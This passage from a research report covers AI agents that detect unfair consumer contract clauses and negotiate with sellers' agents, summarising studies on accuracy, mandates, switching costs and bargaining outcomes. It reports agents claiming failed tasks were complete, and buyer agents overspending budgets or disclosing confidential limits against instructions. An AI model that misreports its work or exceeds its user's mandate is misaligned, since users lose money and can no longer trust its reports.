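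The basic prompt was only a request for a label. The firmest one included instructions to ignore polite phrasing, focus on users' rights and not hesitate to choose a strong label when a clause created a significant imbalance.

| Language | Accuracy, basic prompt | Accuracy, firmest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 66% |
| German | 45% | 63% |
| Italian | 43% | 61% |
| Polish | 52% | 65% |

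With the basic prompt, the model was too lenient. It often called potentially unfair clauses clearly fair, and clearly unfair ones only potentially unfair. This is the opposite of the over-flagging in *Text to Trust*, where the prompt listed types of unfair clause. The firmest prompt sometimes labelled potentially unfair clauses clearly unfair. Changing a few sentences in a prompt is therefore likely to shift the balance between misses and false flags, so developers can't rely on scores from the old prompt.

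Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at legal questions in general. Ioannou and colleagues also gave two generations of Gemini Flash multiple-choice questions from law exams. Accuracy rose from 48% with version 1.5 to 74% with version 2.5 in English, but only from 40% to 51% in German, so the gap between the languages grew from 8 to 23 percentage points. They did not test version 2.5 on the contract clauses.

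Translation is one way around the shortage of labelled contracts in other languages. Galassi and colleagues collected the terms of 50 services in the same four languages, 200 documents in all, and labelled the clauses in each. Using support vector machines, they compared a detector trained in each language with an English detector that read translated contracts.

| Contract language | F1, detector trained in that language | F1, English detector with Google Translate | F1, English detector with Apache Joshua |
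|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64% | 68% | 54% |
| Italian | 62% | 64% | 54% |
| Polish | 63% | 65% | 51% |

The English detector did at least as well on good translations as a detector trained in the original language. On translations from Apache Joshua, an older and weaker program, its F1 was 9 to 12 points lower than that detector's, mostly because it missed more unfair clauses. In German, recall fell from 69% with Google Translate to 44% with Joshua, while precision rose slightly. A user would see a short list of mostly reasonable flags, with no sign that the poor translation had caused the detector to miss other unfair clauses.

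The test also favoured translation. The wording of the 150 German, Italian and Polish documents suggests that at least 68 were translated from the English terms. Translating them back into English would tend to restore phrases found in the detector's training data. A lease that a landlord's lawyer drafted in German would not have this advantage.

Different language versions of a contract may not contain the same clauses. Spotify's English terms made its privacy policy part of the agreement, but the German version left this out. An agent that used the English page because it was easier to read could warn a German user about a clause missing from their version. Choosing the right version can also be hard, because some contracts state that the English text prevails over a conflicting translation.

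### Contracts written after training

Companies revise their terms, so a detector's training data gradually goes out of date. The UNFAIR-ToS benchmark provides a limited test of how this affects accuracy, because its test contracts are a year newer than the latest training contracts. But that one-year gap dates from almost a decade ago, so the results are weak evidence of how well a detector would handle terms written in 2026.

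*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) provides newer evidence, though for business contracts and a different task. The study hid a clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts from EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to pick the missing clause from a set of options. Those two models' training data ended in August 2025, and 112 of the contracts were filed later, so the two models could hardly have memorised those 112.

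The models chose correctly 87% of the time, with individual scores from 84% to 92%. Recent wording evidently caused little difficulty, but accuracy fell when the content was unusual. It was 93.6% when the missing clause was the usual one for such a contract and about 60% when the researchers reversed a contract's orientation. The models appear to combine what a contract contains with expectations about standard wording.

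Assuming that a contract follows the usual terms could be risky for a consumer's agent, which most needs to notice unusual clauses. For example, a model that expects every subscription to allow cancellation on 30 days' notice might miss a clause that requires 60.

Asking several models and taking a majority vote would not necessarily catch the mistake, because the six models in the study often made the same errors. All six failed on the same five contracts, and 15 contracts accounted for about three-quarters of the errors.

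### Wrong and invented law

A detector can flag the right clause for the wrong reason, or support a false flag with a rule that doesn't exist. Braun and Matthes asked GPT-3.5 to explain its labels for German clauses. The model described a clause that made customers pay for return shipping as potentially invalid, citing section 357 of the German Civil Code. Until 2014, the law protected customers from these costs for purchases over €40, but the section now states the opposite. Braun and Matthes suggest that the model was probably trained on more texts about the old rule than the new one.

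This kind of mistake is hard for a user to spot because the section is real and the explanation was once correct. A model that relies on older texts may also overlook and accept a term that a country has since banned.

Giving a model access to legal documents reduces such errors but doesn't remove them. In a 2024 study, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a legal database before answering. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of the answers contained false statements or cited sources that did not support them. The questions concerned American law and were aimed at lawyers, and the products have changed since. For a consumer's agent, citations that don't support the answer matter most, because a program can easily check that a cited law exists but has to read the law to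 check that it supports the claim.

Models also make legal mistakes when they write clauses, so an agent that proposes new wording could offer to give up more of the user's rights than the seller asked for. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) examined clauses drafted by several models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Warranty clauses often contained overly broad disclaimers without the exceptions that consumer law requires. Some waiver clauses made users give up all legal claims permanently.

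### The strongest models of late 2026

No published study appears to test how well the strongest late-2026 models detect unfair consumer terms. Badhe and Tiwari's study comes closest, but it used the lightweight Gemini model to label the clauses and the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon only to write the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote rules, but only for a hate-speech dataset. The researchers used that dataset to check whether their rules would work with other models, so it is unclear whether the contract rules would.

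The strongest models would probably do better than those in the tables above, judging by progress on law exams and results on new commercial contracts. It is hard to guess how much better, partly because lawyers would disagree about some clauses, and a more capable model can't settle those disagreements. A very high score on CLAUDETTE's clauses could also overstate a model's accuracy on unfamiliar contracts, because CLAUDETTE's contracts and labels have been public for years and may be in the model's training data.

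The base rate can be used to set a target for false flags. For 90% of its flags to be correct on a contract where 11% of the clauses are unfair, a detector with 90% recall could wrongly flag only about one in 80 acceptable clauses. In *Text to Trust*, BERT wrongly flagged about one in nine, and o3-mini about one in seven. On the storage contract, where 5% of the clauses are unfair, the limit would be about one in 190, or roughly one false flag in every three such contracts.

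## Choosing to refuse, renegotiate or accept a term

An agent that finds a suspect clause has to decide whether to refuse, renegotiate or accept it, and the right decision depends on the user as well as the clause.

### Turning wishes into a mandate

If the mandate contains only a budget, the agent has to guess what its user thinks of everything else in the contract. A fuller mandate tells it what to do with different kinds of term. For photo storage, it might look like this:

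| Part of the mandate | Example |
|---|---|
| Budget | At most €12 a month, including any setup fee |
| Refuse | A price rise during the first year with no right to leave |
| Ask first | Renewal for more than a month; compulsory arbitration |
| Accept | Local law and courts; suspension for non-payment |
| Stop and consult | The terms are missing, or differ from the version the agent checked |

An agent's list of terms to refuse has to be short. Lippi and colleagues found suspect clauses on unilateral changes in 49 of their 50 platform contracts, so an agent that refused all such clauses would have rejected all but one of the contracts. Refusing suspect arbitration clauses is more practical, since 22 of the 50 contracts had none.

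Few people could write such a list unaided. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, suggest that the agent briefly interview its user. They compare the interview to "Five Wishes", an American form on which patients record their preferences for care at the end of life. The agent would then use the answers to infer the user's preferences about terms the interview didn't cover. Somebody who won't share their location with advertisers would probably refuse to share their contacts too, but the agent could infer little from that answer about their views on arbitration.

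Vague instructions cause mistakes even when the consumer wants something simple. In an experiment in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents committed 23 violations in 56 trials with an ordinary prompt. They committed eight in another 56 trials when the prompt also stated the condition to meet and the deadline, and told them to keep checking until the task succeeded or time ran out. The agents rarely noticed their failures, and reported all 23 in the first group and six of the eight in the second as complete.

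A separate program should therefore enforce the most important limits. In the same study, software outside the model blocked all 117 attempts to use tools that the task did not allow. A checkout program could likewise hold an order until a second check finds no terms on the refuse list.

The wording of a mandate also affects how much a seller can learn from the agent's behaviour. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave agents shopping for headphones either a description of the customer or a confidential budget. Another model read the conversations and estimated the most each customer would pay. For every extra dollar the customer would pay, its estimate rose by a dollar when agents had descriptions and by 21 cents when they had budgets. A mandate for "strong noise cancellation, at most $200" may therefore reveal less than one that describes the customer as a consultant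 who flies every week, although agents sometimes reveal budgets too.

If an agent asked about every term it flagged, the user would still have to read the fine print. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) proposes a rule for sellers that would also suit agents. Sellers could enforce a term that is worse than the typical consumer expects only if they put it in a standard warning box. They would have to list the most important terms first and leave out any that met expectations. An agent could use its own user's expectations instead of the typical consumer's. For the photo plan, it might ask one question about renewal and skip the governing law.

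The agent should also consult the user when the terms change, because a user who accepted renewal at €10 a month has not necessarily accepted it at €15. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a formal consent model for agents, warns that an agent may keep using a service under outdated terms while its user's legal exposure grows.

### Five responses to a bad clause

Refusing the contract and buying nothing is the simplest response. It works when the clause is on the refuse list and the user can do without the purchase. A user who refuses a photo backup contract, for example, avoids the clause but still has no backup of their photos.

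An agent can ask the seller to remove a clause in a single message. In the EU, this is also legally safer than negotiating new wording. The request is most likely to work with a landlord or a small business, where the person who answers may have the power to change the contract. Large online companies almost never negotiate. Pasquale and Carter explain that platforms write their terms to satisfy regulators and courts rather than individual customers, so even a very attractive offer would probably fail. People who bargain over price don't necessarily bargain over terms either. American car buyers have long haggled with dealers, but according to a 1970 article, they did not haggle over the contract of sale.

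Some sellers offer better terms for more money, such as a refundable hotel rate, or a storage plan that costs €12 a month when bought monthly and €10 a month when bought yearly. The agent can buy the better terms without negotiating. It should first check that the user wouldn't be paying for a right they already have by law, such as a cooling-off period.

Using another seller is often the only way to avoid a standard term and still get the product. Agents make this much easier. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), whose authors are mostly at Microsoft Research, argues that agents make search easier and more informative because they can contact more firms and ask about details missing from a listing. For example, an agent might ask a caterer about a guest's dietary restriction. An agent could also ask five storage companies for their cancellation deadlines. Switching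 doesn't help when every seller uses the same clause, and it becomes harder once the user has ten years of photos to move.

The last option is to accept the contract knowing that the clause may be unenforceable. The storage plan's arbitration clause is a good candidate for this in the UK, at least for small claims, but not in the US. Even if a clause is void, the seller may still charge the card, and getting the money back takes effort.

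Users also risk obeying clauses that don't bind them. Arbel and Becher (2022), in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, call this overcompliance and warn that it could happen if AI tools explain contracts without identifying the unenforceable terms. An agent that accepts such a clause should tell its user that the clause probably has no effect, and record this for any later dispute.

### When switching pays

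Suppose the storage plan costs €10 a month and renews automatically for a year, while a rival charges €11 and doesn't renew. The user is otherwise indifferent between them. Over the first year, the rival costs €12 more. The agent can compare this with the expected cost of the renewal clause:

expected cost = chance that the flag is right × chance of an unwanted year × cost of that year

If the agent is certain about the clause and there is a 15% chance that the user will end up paying €120 for a year they don't want, the expected cost is 0.15 × €120 = €18. This is more than €12, so switching is cheaper on average.

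One detector had a reconstructed precision of 49% on ordinary contracts. If the flag has only that chance of being right, the expected cost falls to 0.49 × €18, or about €9. Switching would then mean paying €12 to avoid an expected loss of about €9.

The agent should check the flag before choosing. There is a 49% chance that the clause is real, in which case switching saves €6 (€18 minus €12). A check that always gave the right answer would therefore be worth about €3. Rereading the clause with a stronger model, or asking the seller whether the plan renews, would normally cost far less. Interrupting the user for ten minutes might not be worth it.

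The 15% is the least certain number in the calculation. Switching pays only if the chance of an unwanted year is above 10%, and few users could say whether theirs is 8% or 15%. The agent could estimate it from how many subscriptions the user has forgotten to cancel before. The expected cost also depends on the law. A German customer can leave a renewed standard service contract on a month's notice, so forgetting to cancel might cost €20 instead of €120, and the clause's expected cost would be only €3.

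An agent that can cancel for the user may find it easier to accept a term and cancel later than to refuse or renegotiate it. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market with language models as the customers, their agents and the sellers. Each rental came with an extra service that the customer had to cancel by a deadline. Customers cancelled in time on 36% of rentals without an agent, 93% with an agent that only gave advice and reminders, and 97% with one that could cancel for them. When the seller accepted cancellations only by phone, customers with an agent succeeded at most 13% of the time.

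These rates can be applied to the storage plan, though remembering a deadline a year away is a different task from cancelling an extra on a one-day rental. Suppose the 15% is the product of a 25% chance that the user no longer wants the storage and a 60% chance that, if so, they miss the deadline.

| Situation | Chance of missing the deadline | Expected cost of the clause | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
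| User has to remember | 60% | €18 | Rival |
| Agent gives advice and reminders | 7% | €2.10 | Original |
| Agent can cancel online | 3% | €0.90 | Original |
| Seller accepts cancellation only by phone | 87% | €26.10 | Rival |

If the agent can cancel online, it should accept the renewal clause and cancel on time. The cancellation method may therefore matter more than the renewal clause, so the agent should check how to cancel before signing up.

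### The informed minority

Switching could also help people who have no agent. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) makes the classic argument for this. Some customers compare offers and leave sellers whose offers are bad. In a mass market, it costs a seller too much to identify these customers and write a separate contract for each group. If enough customers compare, the seller does best to offer everyone the terms that keep those who do. In one example, based on rough figures for clothes dryers, a market could be competitive even if two-thirds of customers knew only the price they paid.

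Economists and judges have often used this "informed minority" argument against regulating standard terms. The argument holds only if the minority is much larger than the one or two in a thousand software shoppers who open the licence agreement. In a 2009 version of their study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen estimated that improving one term, by offering maintenance and support, would cost a software company more than losing every informed customer. They thought this would probably still be true with ten to a hundred times as many informed customers, or roughly 2% to 20% of shoppers.

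Marotta-Wurgler says in NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print* that displaying contracts more prominently did not significantly increase readership. Even a reward may go unnoticed. The software company PC Pitstop promised a possible payment to people who read a clause in its licence, and Ayres and Schwartz report that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000 prize.

Agents could change this by reading and understanding the terms for consumers. Bakos and colleagues conclude in the 2014 version of their paper that this is the main obstacle, since opening the terms online is already easy. But even over the Black Friday weekend, agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases, too few to pressure sellers into improving a term when doing so is expensive, and some of those agents probably never opened the terms. If agents reach the 10% that Oteh expects in late 2027, they might have some influence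 over terms that cost sellers little to improve.

Huang and Xiao's simulation suggests what might happen if agents became much more common. Half of the renters received an agent, and sellers could not see which renters had one. An agent that could act for its user saved $13.70 a day before sellers adapted and $8.70 afterwards. Sellers cut their fees but raised the daily rate by about $4.40. Renters who never had an agent also benefited from the lower fees, and the share of their rentals on which they paid for the extra service fell by 30 percentage points. But because of the higher daily rate, their total spending did not detectably change.

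This only partly supports Schwartz and Wilde. Better terms spread to people without agents, but those people saved no money. The simulated renters also read the terms on 82.5% of days, hundreds of times more often than real shoppers do, so informed customers were hardly a minority even before agents were introduced.

The argument is weaker still if sellers can tell agents from people. Schwartz and Wilde acknowledged that the benefit to other customers would disappear if sellers could discriminate. They used a shop with 50 expert and 50 inexpert customers to explain why discriminating would be difficult. If half the products are good, the experts want 50 good ones and the others pick another 25 by luck, so the shop runs short and has to stock more. With 75 good products, demand rises to about 87, and the shop is short again.

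An online shop can show each visitor a different selection of products. Forter already identifies orders placed by agents, and some agents check out through a special protocol, to which a seller could attach separate terms. Language models have also made it cheaper to draft a second contract. A seller could keep the renewal clause for human customers and remove it for agents that would otherwise leave. Arbel and Becher list worse terms for people without AI tools among the main risks of the technology.

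*Private Again* (2026) makes the more hopeful argument that sellers can't discriminate by steering products away from particular groups if the agent withholds its user's location, purchase history and inferred demographics. This could protect users from personalised prices, but it wouldn't stop a seller from separating agents from people, which only requires knowing that the customer is software.

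Many users may also care only about price. Schwartz and Wilde recognised that a market might have enough comparison shoppers to keep prices low but too few to keep terms fair, because terms are harder to compare. If every seller in a market hides the same costly clause in small print, price competition can still leave customers paying more than they realise. Agents could make this worse if most mandates contain only a budget, because a seller that charges €10 with a harsh renewal clause will then win more orders than one that charges €11 without it.

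*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) found that more accurate agents don't necessarily solve the problem. In its simulated subscription market, two sellers could each choose among three markups and three ways of describing their fees, and a language model then bought from one of them or from neither. The model chose the best offer 84% of the time when it had a calculator and 69% of the time when it instead received a verified total price for each offer. Consumers did better with the calculator as long as the test gave every combination of seller choices equal weight.

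Ning then worked out which choices would be stable, meaning that neither seller could gain by changing its own. In the worst stable outcome, consumers gained 33 units with the calculator and 53 with verified totals. A buyer that makes few mistakes can still be profitable to exploit if those mistakes fall on high-margin offers. The reversal is uncertain because repeating the calculation on resampled scenarios gave a range that included no difference. Even so, a developer can't assume that an agent that does better on today's contracts will get its users better deals once sellers adapt to it.

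### Agents that decline privacy terms

Pasquale and Carter, in an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describe agents that would simply turn down objectionable privacy terms. They are responding to Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu, who regard most online privacy policies as "pseudo-contracts" that courts should not enforce. If courts agreed, companies would have to ask for customers' data in short, clear terms. Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read even a few paragraphs. They expect people to delegate the task to agents, which would compare each request with the user's stated preferences and automatically decline unwanted ones.

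Declining a term helps only if the user can keep the service. Under Kar and Yu's approach, a customer who declined would still have a basic contract and the protection of ordinary privacy law. Pasquale and Carter suggest legislation could also stop companies from cutting off existing customers who decline new terms. California already forbids businesses from discriminating against people who exercise their privacy rights. Without such rules, a user whose agent declines a storage company's privacy terms usually can't use the storage.

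The article warns that these agents could turn public protection into private choice. One way this could happen is that companies that want data build and promote their own agents. Such an agent might play down the risks of a term, or collect data itself while claiming to need it for its explanations. App stores could rank these agents above stricter ones. If companies that profit from data control the tools people use to object to its collection, the result would be what Pasquale and Carter call "a privatization of data protection policy".

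The second danger exists even if every agent is loyal. A bank might offer a small discount to customers who let its app track what they do in other apps. Each customer could sensibly accept, because one person's data is worth little. Once millions have accepted, the bank has a very valuable database that it paid almost nothing for. Pasquale and Carter propose that companies pay people at least 66% of the expected value of their data, or an equivalent royalty. They offer the percentage only as a starting point, and they expect companies to hire experts to argue that the data is worth less.

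Proposed remedies for disloyal agents include licensing, a legal duty to act in the user's interest, and agents that governments build or subsidise. The European Law Institute's model rules would require providers to disclose conflicts of interest before a consumer agrees to use an agent. Pasquale and Carter note that people may not read those disclosures.

The expected-cost calculation for the storage plan has a similar weakness, because it counts only the user's own losses. A ban on class actions might cost one customer a few cents in expectation, so an agent would accept it for a discount of €1. If every customer's agent did the same, the company could overcharge all of them by €30 with little risk that anyone would sue. Users can include a refusal on principle in the mandate, but most would have little reason to.

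Pasquale and Carter consider agents a second-best solution. They think strong data regulation might well be better but is very unlikely at the federal level in the US. They are "cautiously optimistic" that agents are worth trying because the present situation is so one-sided. Arbel and Becher worry that the technology could weaken public protection if judges and policymakers become less vigilant too soon because machines can now read contracts. People without an agent would then lose the most. A law that voids a clause protects them too, without requiring anyone to write a mandate.

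## Bargaining with the seller's agent

When a consumer's agent asks for a lower price or a better clause, the seller's AI agent may answer. The storage company's agent might have instructions to ask $10 a month, go no lower than $8 and give up the renewal clause only as a last resort. The consumer's agent doesn't know these instructions. It knows that its user would pay up to $12, and the company's agent can charge more if it finds that out.

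Most experiments in which a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's agent have been about price. The side with the weaker model usually gets the worse deal, but the results differ on how much it loses and whether a weak model costs buyers or sellers more.

### Where the seller's advantage comes from

The capability gap is the difference in bargaining skill between the models the two sides use. A business can afford the strongest model because a small gain on each sale adds up over thousands of sales. The consumer's agent may be a free one or a small model that runs on a phone.

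Each side also has private information. The storage company knows its costs, the discounts it has given before and how many customers forget to cancel. The consumer's agent has access to the user's budget and rival companies' offers. The company's information is mostly safe in its own records, but the consumer's agent can reveal the budget in a single careless message.

Sellers can usually be patient. A company with a million customers can wait for any one of them, but someone whose phone is full wants more storage today.

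Sellers bargain over the same product far more often than individual buyers do. A person buys photo storage once every few years, but the company might negotiate that sale hundreds of times a day, and can learn which reply to a request for a discount earns it the most. It can also use this experience to train a specialised agent. According to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), such training makes agents better at bargaining, while general models tend to fixate on the bids in front of them and neglect other candidates.

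*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The people and the language models gained about equally. The custom agents gained the most, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. A company can accept many rejections if the remaining deals are good enough, but a consumer who needs one storage plan can't offset a rejection with gains from hundreds of other attempts.

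The provider of a popular consumer agent could also learn from its many negotiations with the same companies, but only if its users let it reuse their conversations.

### What patience is worth

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how patience affects a bargain. In his model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and both wait a round after each rejection. A side's patience is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of the money's value that remains for it after each round of waiting. A side with a patience of 0.90 loses 10% of the remaining value each round.

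Let d1 be the patience of the side that proposes first, and d2 the patience of the second side. Let x be the share the first side keeps when it proposes, and y the share the second side keeps when it proposes.

1. The first side has to leave the second just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = d2 × y.
2. The same reasoning applies when the second side proposes, so 1 − y = d1 × x.
3. Combining the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

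x = (1 − d2) ÷ (1 − d1 × d2)

If the storage user would pay up to $12 a month and the company would accept as little as $8, they have $4 a month to divide. The table assumes the buyer proposes first and the seller's patience is 0.95.

| Buyer's patience | Buyer's share of the $4 | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34% | $10.62 |
| 0.95 | 51% | $9.95 |
| 0.98 | 72% | $9.10 |

Raising the buyer's patience from 0.90 to 0.98 saves the buyer about $18 a year. The effect is so large because the split depends on how much each side loses by waiting, relative to the other. At 0.90, the buyer loses 10% per round and the seller loses 5%, so the buyer gets about a third. At 0.98, the buyer loses only 2% per round. Who goes first hardly matters here. If the seller made the first proposal, the buyer would still get 31% at 0.90 and 71% at 0.98.

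The formula assumes that both sides know each other's patience, reason perfectly and have no other offers. A rival plan at $9 would change the result, because even a very impatient buyer would have no reason to pay more. It is also unclear what patience means for software that can exchange ten messages in a minute. The user loses almost nothing by waiting that long, and the result depends heavily on how the developer instructs the agent.

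### Strong and weak agents in a consumer market

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the financial cost of a capability gap between agents. They collected 100 real products (electronic devices, vehicles and homes) and randomly chose 50 for the negotiations. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

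The seller's agent knew the retail price and the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its budget, which had five levels:

- 20% above the retail price
- the retail price
- halfway between the retail price and the wholesale cost
- the wholesale cost
- 20% below the wholesale cost, where the right decision was to walk away.

The agents had at most 30 rounds to negotiate. Another model, GPT-4o, extracted the latest price from the conversation and determined whether the buyer had accepted it.

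The o3 model bargained best overall and GPT-3.5 worst. In a separate test of six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger versions got better deals in both roles.

To estimate the losses, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and replaced it on one side with a weaker model. The table shows payments relative to those made when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Change in payment |
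|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

A shopper's discount depended far more on the seller's agent than on their own. Weak buyer agents paid up to about 2% more, while weak seller agents took in up to 14% less. The heatmap of all pairings has a similar pattern. Changing the buyer model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but changing the seller model moved it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

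One likely reason is that the retail price limits how much a buyer can lose. When both agents were strong, they settled about 6% below retail, so a buyer's agent that accepted the retail price without bargaining would have paid only 6% or 7% more. A public price limits the buyer's loss in the same way in any shop, as long as the agent never pays more than that price.

The 14% fall in revenue also cuts the seller's profit by a larger percentage, because the seller's costs stay the same. If a product costs the seller $75 and its price falls from $100 to $86, profit drops from $25 to $11, a loss of more than half. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to buy a good agent, and consumers are likely to face one.

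The percentages in the table come from only the 39 negotiations in which all seven pairings reached a deal. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate the result, making it weak evidence about phones or subscriptions.

### How buyers' agents lost money

Some agents exceeded the budget, including Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. o3 did so more often than GPT-4o-mini (2.7% versus 0.4%), despite being a much better bargainer. No agent exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so the breaches affected the users with the least to spend.

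Agents for users with generous budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price. In many of these cases, the seller's agent asked about the budget early in the conversation. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the budget secret unless revealing it was necessary, but many agents revealed it immediately. The seller's agent then made an offer close to that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models all overpaid at times, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not.

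Agents with large budgets also settled early, often accepting the first price below their limit instead of seeking a lower one. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this difference probably arises because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can buy only at a discount.

In other negotiations, some buyers' agents, especially Qwen2.5-7B with a low budget, kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until they reached the 30-round limit. This wastes computing time and leaves the user without the product.

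The experiment has other limits. Its models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs, so any finding that a seller sold at a loss depends on those estimates. The agents bargained over price alone, so an agent that accepted a very unfavorable cancellation clause in return for a discount would have scored well.

### Better models make fewer blunders

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine newer models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in 9,840 wholesale trade negotiations. A buyer who knew whether demand was high or low negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a seller who didn't. Both sides had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money.

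The weakest model from each company, which Liang and Xu call the baseline tier, accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-tier models accepted them in 0.6%, and flagships such as GPT-5.2 in 0.0%. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason this way and failed in 2.9%.

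Buyers made these mistakes more often than sellers (5.1% against 1.4%). The seller only had to check that the payment covered its costs, while the buyer had to estimate what the goods would earn when demand was uncertain. Judging a contract clause is more like the buyer's task, because the cost of a renewal clause depends on whether the user will still want the storage in a year.

Stronger models avoid most outright losses, but the capability gap still affects who gets the better deal. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with its smaller sibling, GPT-5-mini, and measured the buyer's share of the total gain:

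| | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses GPT-5.2** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **Buyer uses GPT-5-mini** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Upgrading the buyer's agent improved the buyer's result by 10.4 percentage points against the weaker seller but only 2.7 against the stronger one. If large companies use strong agents, a consumer who pays for a better one may gain little, at least on price.

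General capability also doesn't reliably predict how well a model bargains when the models come from different companies. In matches between flagship models, Gemini 3 Pro kept 67% of the gain as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept 27% as a seller, although it is a very capable model. The cause is unknown, and the next version of each model may behave differently.

### Telling an agent to be patient

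The wholesale experiment also tested Rubinstein's idea. Each agent's instructions stated both sides' patience as numbers. Buyers took 71% of the gain when their patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40% when the numbers were reversed. The theory predicted roughly 91% and 13%. Buyers did get more when they were the more patient side, as expected, but the splits were much closer to even than predicted.

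The experiment's main factors explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion. Differences between companies' models and chance could account for much of the rest.

A developer can tell the agent that the user is more or less patient than they really are. The results don't support telling every agent to be extremely patient as a general rule. When little was lost by waiting, all nine models did best on average as sellers if their instructions stated the true, high patience, but five of the nine did better as buyers if the instructions understated it. Both sides also saw the stated numbers, which a real seller would not see. Developers therefore have to test the particular model to find the best instruction.

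### Real belongings and crowded markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and told an AI agent in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

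The company ran three more markets in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus earned $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were about 13% and 12% of a typical purchase. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

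A weak agent thus cost buyers about as much as sellers, unlike in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The difference may come from the goods. A used bike has no published retail price to protect a buyer whose agent can't estimate its value. Rent, repairs and second-hand purchases are more like the bike in this respect than like a new television, which has a retail price.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals about the same as people with the stronger agent did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the midpoint). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the agent got a good price. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and a company's agent would probably bargain harder.

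Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. One participant asked their agent to write like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it advertised for a bike with "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket", which revealed its limit to every seller in the market before anyone had made an offer.

A buyer who can go elsewhere is in a much stronger position, but only if the buyer's agent looks for other offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. All the models were severely biased towards the first proposal they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a good offer. A storage company could exploit this bias by instantly offering a mediocre plan.

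When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list. Bansal and colleagues suggest that irrelevant conversations filled the agents' working memory and made a poor early offer more likely. These are 2025 models, and the newest ones may handle long lists better.

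### From price to clauses

None of these experiments tested how agents bargain over the standard terms of a consumer contract. The closest evidence comes from a competition that used contracts with several terms and from a simulated market where sellers could hide their actions.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues had 278 people write instructions for AI agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations. Some were over the price of a chair, and others were over a rental or employment contract. In the contract negotiations, an agent could give way on one issue in return for a larger gain on another.

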